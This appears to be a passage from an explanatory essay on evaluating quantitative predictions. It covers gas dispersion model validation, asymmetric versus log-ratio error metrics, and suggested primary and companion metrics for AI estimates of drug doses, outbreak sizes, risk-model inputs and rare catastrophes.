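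Requiring half of a model's predictions to be within a factor of two ignores how far off the other half are. *Impact of Alternative Dispersion Model Validation Methods* (Gant, Coldrick and colleagues, 2016) compared the gas dispersion model DRIFT with field tests of liquefied gas. At the exact positions of the sensors, 54% of its predictions were within a factor of two of the measurements, so it passed. But its geometric variance, the exponential of the average squared natural-log error, was 1.8 × 10¹³, against a limit of 3.3. The limit corresponds to a typical miss by a factor of 3, and DRIFT's result to a factor of about 250. The predicted gas plume was so narrow that it sometimes passed between the sensors, so the predictions at the sensors were close to zero.

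Using the highest predicted concentration at each distance instead put 78% of predictions within a factor of two and gave a geometric variance of 1.5. It also made the model appear to overestimate on average, whereas the other method had made it appear to underestimate.

US regulators therefore use several criteria together. PHMSA's *Final Environmental Assessment* (2023) tests a model called Phast 8.4 against nine criteria, including limits on bias. Phast failed some of them. In wind-tunnel tests, only 9% of its predicted peak concentrations were within a factor of two, and the predictions tended to be too low. But in field tests, at least 80% of its predicted distances were within a factor of two, and distance determines the safety zone. PHMSA approved the model with an extra "uncertainty factor of two". US rules also set the zone's boundary where the gas concentration falls to 2.5%, half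 the level at which methane can ignite. According to *Vapor Dispersion* (2020), this safety factor was loosely based on how well standard models had matched large field tests.

A model can predict chemical concentrations accurately and still be wrong about the harm they cause. Chang, Hanna and Mazzola (2019) noted that accidental releases of toxic industrial chemicals had caused fewer than ten casualties each, while models often predicted far more. They asked whether the models were wrong or people were running them incorrectly.

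Nuclear risk analysts use a different measure, the error factor. They usually describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, and the error factor is the distribution's 95% quantile divided by its median. The belief with a median of 1,000 has an error factor of 11.8. Despite its name, the error factor measures the analysts' stated uncertainty, not their actual error. To check it, an evaluator would need many components with known failure rates, about 5% of which should be higher than the analysts' median multiplied by the error factor.

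### Testing the conclusion with a second metric

We usually know only roughly how much more harm an underestimate does than an overestimate, so a conclusion that holds at nine to one but not at twelve to one is fragile. Suppose model P is too low by 2 units and too high by 40 on average, with errors in the other direction counted as zero in each average, and model Q is too low by 5 and too high by 10. If underestimates are weighted nine to one, Q has the lower weighted error (55 against 58). At twelve to one, P does (64 against 70). The ranking flips at ten to one. Publishing the average shortfall and the average excess separately lets readers apply their own weights.

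If the models reported 90% quantiles, however, rescoring them at another cost ratio would penalize the models for answering the question they were asked. Collecting whole distributions is better because evaluators can then take the quantile that fits each ratio.

Gerding and colleagues did something similar by averaging the allocation score over a wide range of supply levels. In the week described above, CU-select stayed first and UVA-Ensemble stayed last. USC-SI_kJalpha fell from fourth to eighth of the eleven plans, so a claim about its rank would need to specify the supply level.

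The second metric should also fit the decision. If a ranking changes under a metric nobody would defend for that use, such as absolute error averaged across estimates in minutes and estimates in dollars, the change is no reason to doubt the ranking.

### The case against log-ratio error

Log-ratio error can understate the importance of a twofold miss. Such a miss adds only 0.30 to the score, but a double dose of some drugs can kill. Log-ratio error can also be a poor guide when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose pausing a release costs $10 million and prevents a possible $10 billion catastrophe. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. An estimate of 1 in 1,500 when the truth is 1 in 750 is off by a factor of two and leads to the wrong choice, while an estimate of 1 in 10 million when the truth is 1 in 100,000 is off by a factor of 100 and still leads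 to the right one.

One answer is to measure the log error against the largest miss that would be acceptable:

scaled log error = |ln(estimate / true value)| / ln(largest acceptable factor)

A twofold error scores 3.8 if a drug's safe margin is a factor of 1.2, and 0.43 if it is a factor of 5. Any score above 1 is unacceptable. For threshold decisions, the evaluator can add up the harm from wrong choices. Log-ratio error is still worth reporting alongside either metric, because it reveals mistakes in units and doesn't depend on the threshold, which may change.

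### The case against asymmetric losses

A loss that penalizes underestimates more leads honest forecasters to report numbers they think are probably too high. The forecaster who reports 6,840 is 90% sure the truth is lower. If people mistake that number for a best guess and add their own safety margin, the margins multiply. Suppose a risk model multiplies ten independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural-log units, and someone enters the 90% quantile for each. The chance that the true product exceeds the model's result is then about 1 in 40,000, rather than the 1 in 10 expected of a 90% quantile.

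But a nine-to-one loss doesn't reward unlimited exaggeration. In the first table of this section, reporting 20,000 is slightly worse than reporting the median. The problem comes from using the loss at the wrong stage. Forecasters should supply distributions, or medians if the evaluator wants single numbers, and the decision-maker should apply the asymmetry once at the end. PHMSA's procedure is close to this. Its limits on the models' bias are roughly symmetric, and the safety factor is applied when companies use the model.

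Asymmetric losses also increase false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, up to nine out of ten warnings could be false. That may be the right tradeoff, but false alarms can do more harm than they first seem to, because people stop listening. The ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm should include this effect. If it triples the harm from a false alarm, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Evaluators should count false alarms alongside misses so that this harm is visible.

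### Four AI tasks

**Drug doses.** The marking scheme in the 2026 antibiotic study by Hambrick and colleagues did not account for the size of an error. A better primary metric is the share of doses outside limits that clinicians set for each drug and patient, with overdoses and underdoses counted separately. A second metric, reported alongside it, is the share of doses wrong by a factor of ten or more. Measuring rare errors, such as the two tenfold errors that Claude Opus 5.5 made in Nusrat's tests (2026), takes large samples. Showing that they happen less than once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 answers with no such error.

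**Outbreak or release size.** A planner needs a quantile that reflects how much worse a shortfall is than an excess, so the main metric should be the pinball loss at that quantile. If a shortfall is three times as bad, that is the 75% quantile. A planner who had relied on the AI models' 75% quantiles in the 20-week measles test by Lee and colleagues (2026) would have run short 82% of the time instead of the intended 25%. The weighted interval score on logarithms is a good second metric because it checks the rest of the distribution and keeps large outbreaks from dominating the score. For the size of a gas release, the factor-of-two share and the geometric variance can serve the same purpose.

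**Inputs to AI-risk models.** Barrett and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts to help estimate values for their models of cybercrime. When a model multiplies its inputs, their log-ratio errors add up. If each of ten inputs is 26% too high, the product is ten times too high. If the errors are independent and unbiased, and each input is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of nine. The primary metric should therefore be the signed log-ratio error, reported as an average and a spread. Because an input can be badly wrong and hardly affect the result, the companion metric should be the change in the final risk estimate when the evaluator replaces the language model's number with the reference value.

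When a catastrophe has never happened, outcomes are almost useless for comparing forecasts of it. After ten years without one, a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 per year and one who said 1 in 100,000 differ by only 0.01 in total log penalty. The evaluator has to score the method on related failures that are common enough to measure, as Parulekar and Liu did in 2026. They suggest that a method that overestimates may be better for a conservative audit of catastrophic risk, and a less biased method may be better where false alarms matter more. The Itakura–Saito loss suits the conservative audit. It should be reported with the signed log-ratio error at each level of rarity and the share of zero estimates, to show whether the method gets worse as failures get rarer.

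| Task | Primary metric | Companion metric | What the pair still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Share outside clinical limits, too high and too low | Share off by ten times or more | Choice of the wrong drug, errors in the reference dose, and whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake |
| Outbreak or release size | Pinball loss at the level the costs imply | Weighted interval score on logarithms | Effects of the response on the outcome |
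| Inputs to AI-risk models | Signed log-ratio error, average and spread | Change in the final risk estimate | Missing pathways to harm, and reference values that are themselves guesses |
| Catastrophe with no track record | Itakura–Saito loss on measurable failures | Signed log-ratio error by rarity, with share of zeros | Whether accuracy on those failures carries over to the catastrophe |

The last gap is the hardest to close. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other safety analysis, not as guarantees.
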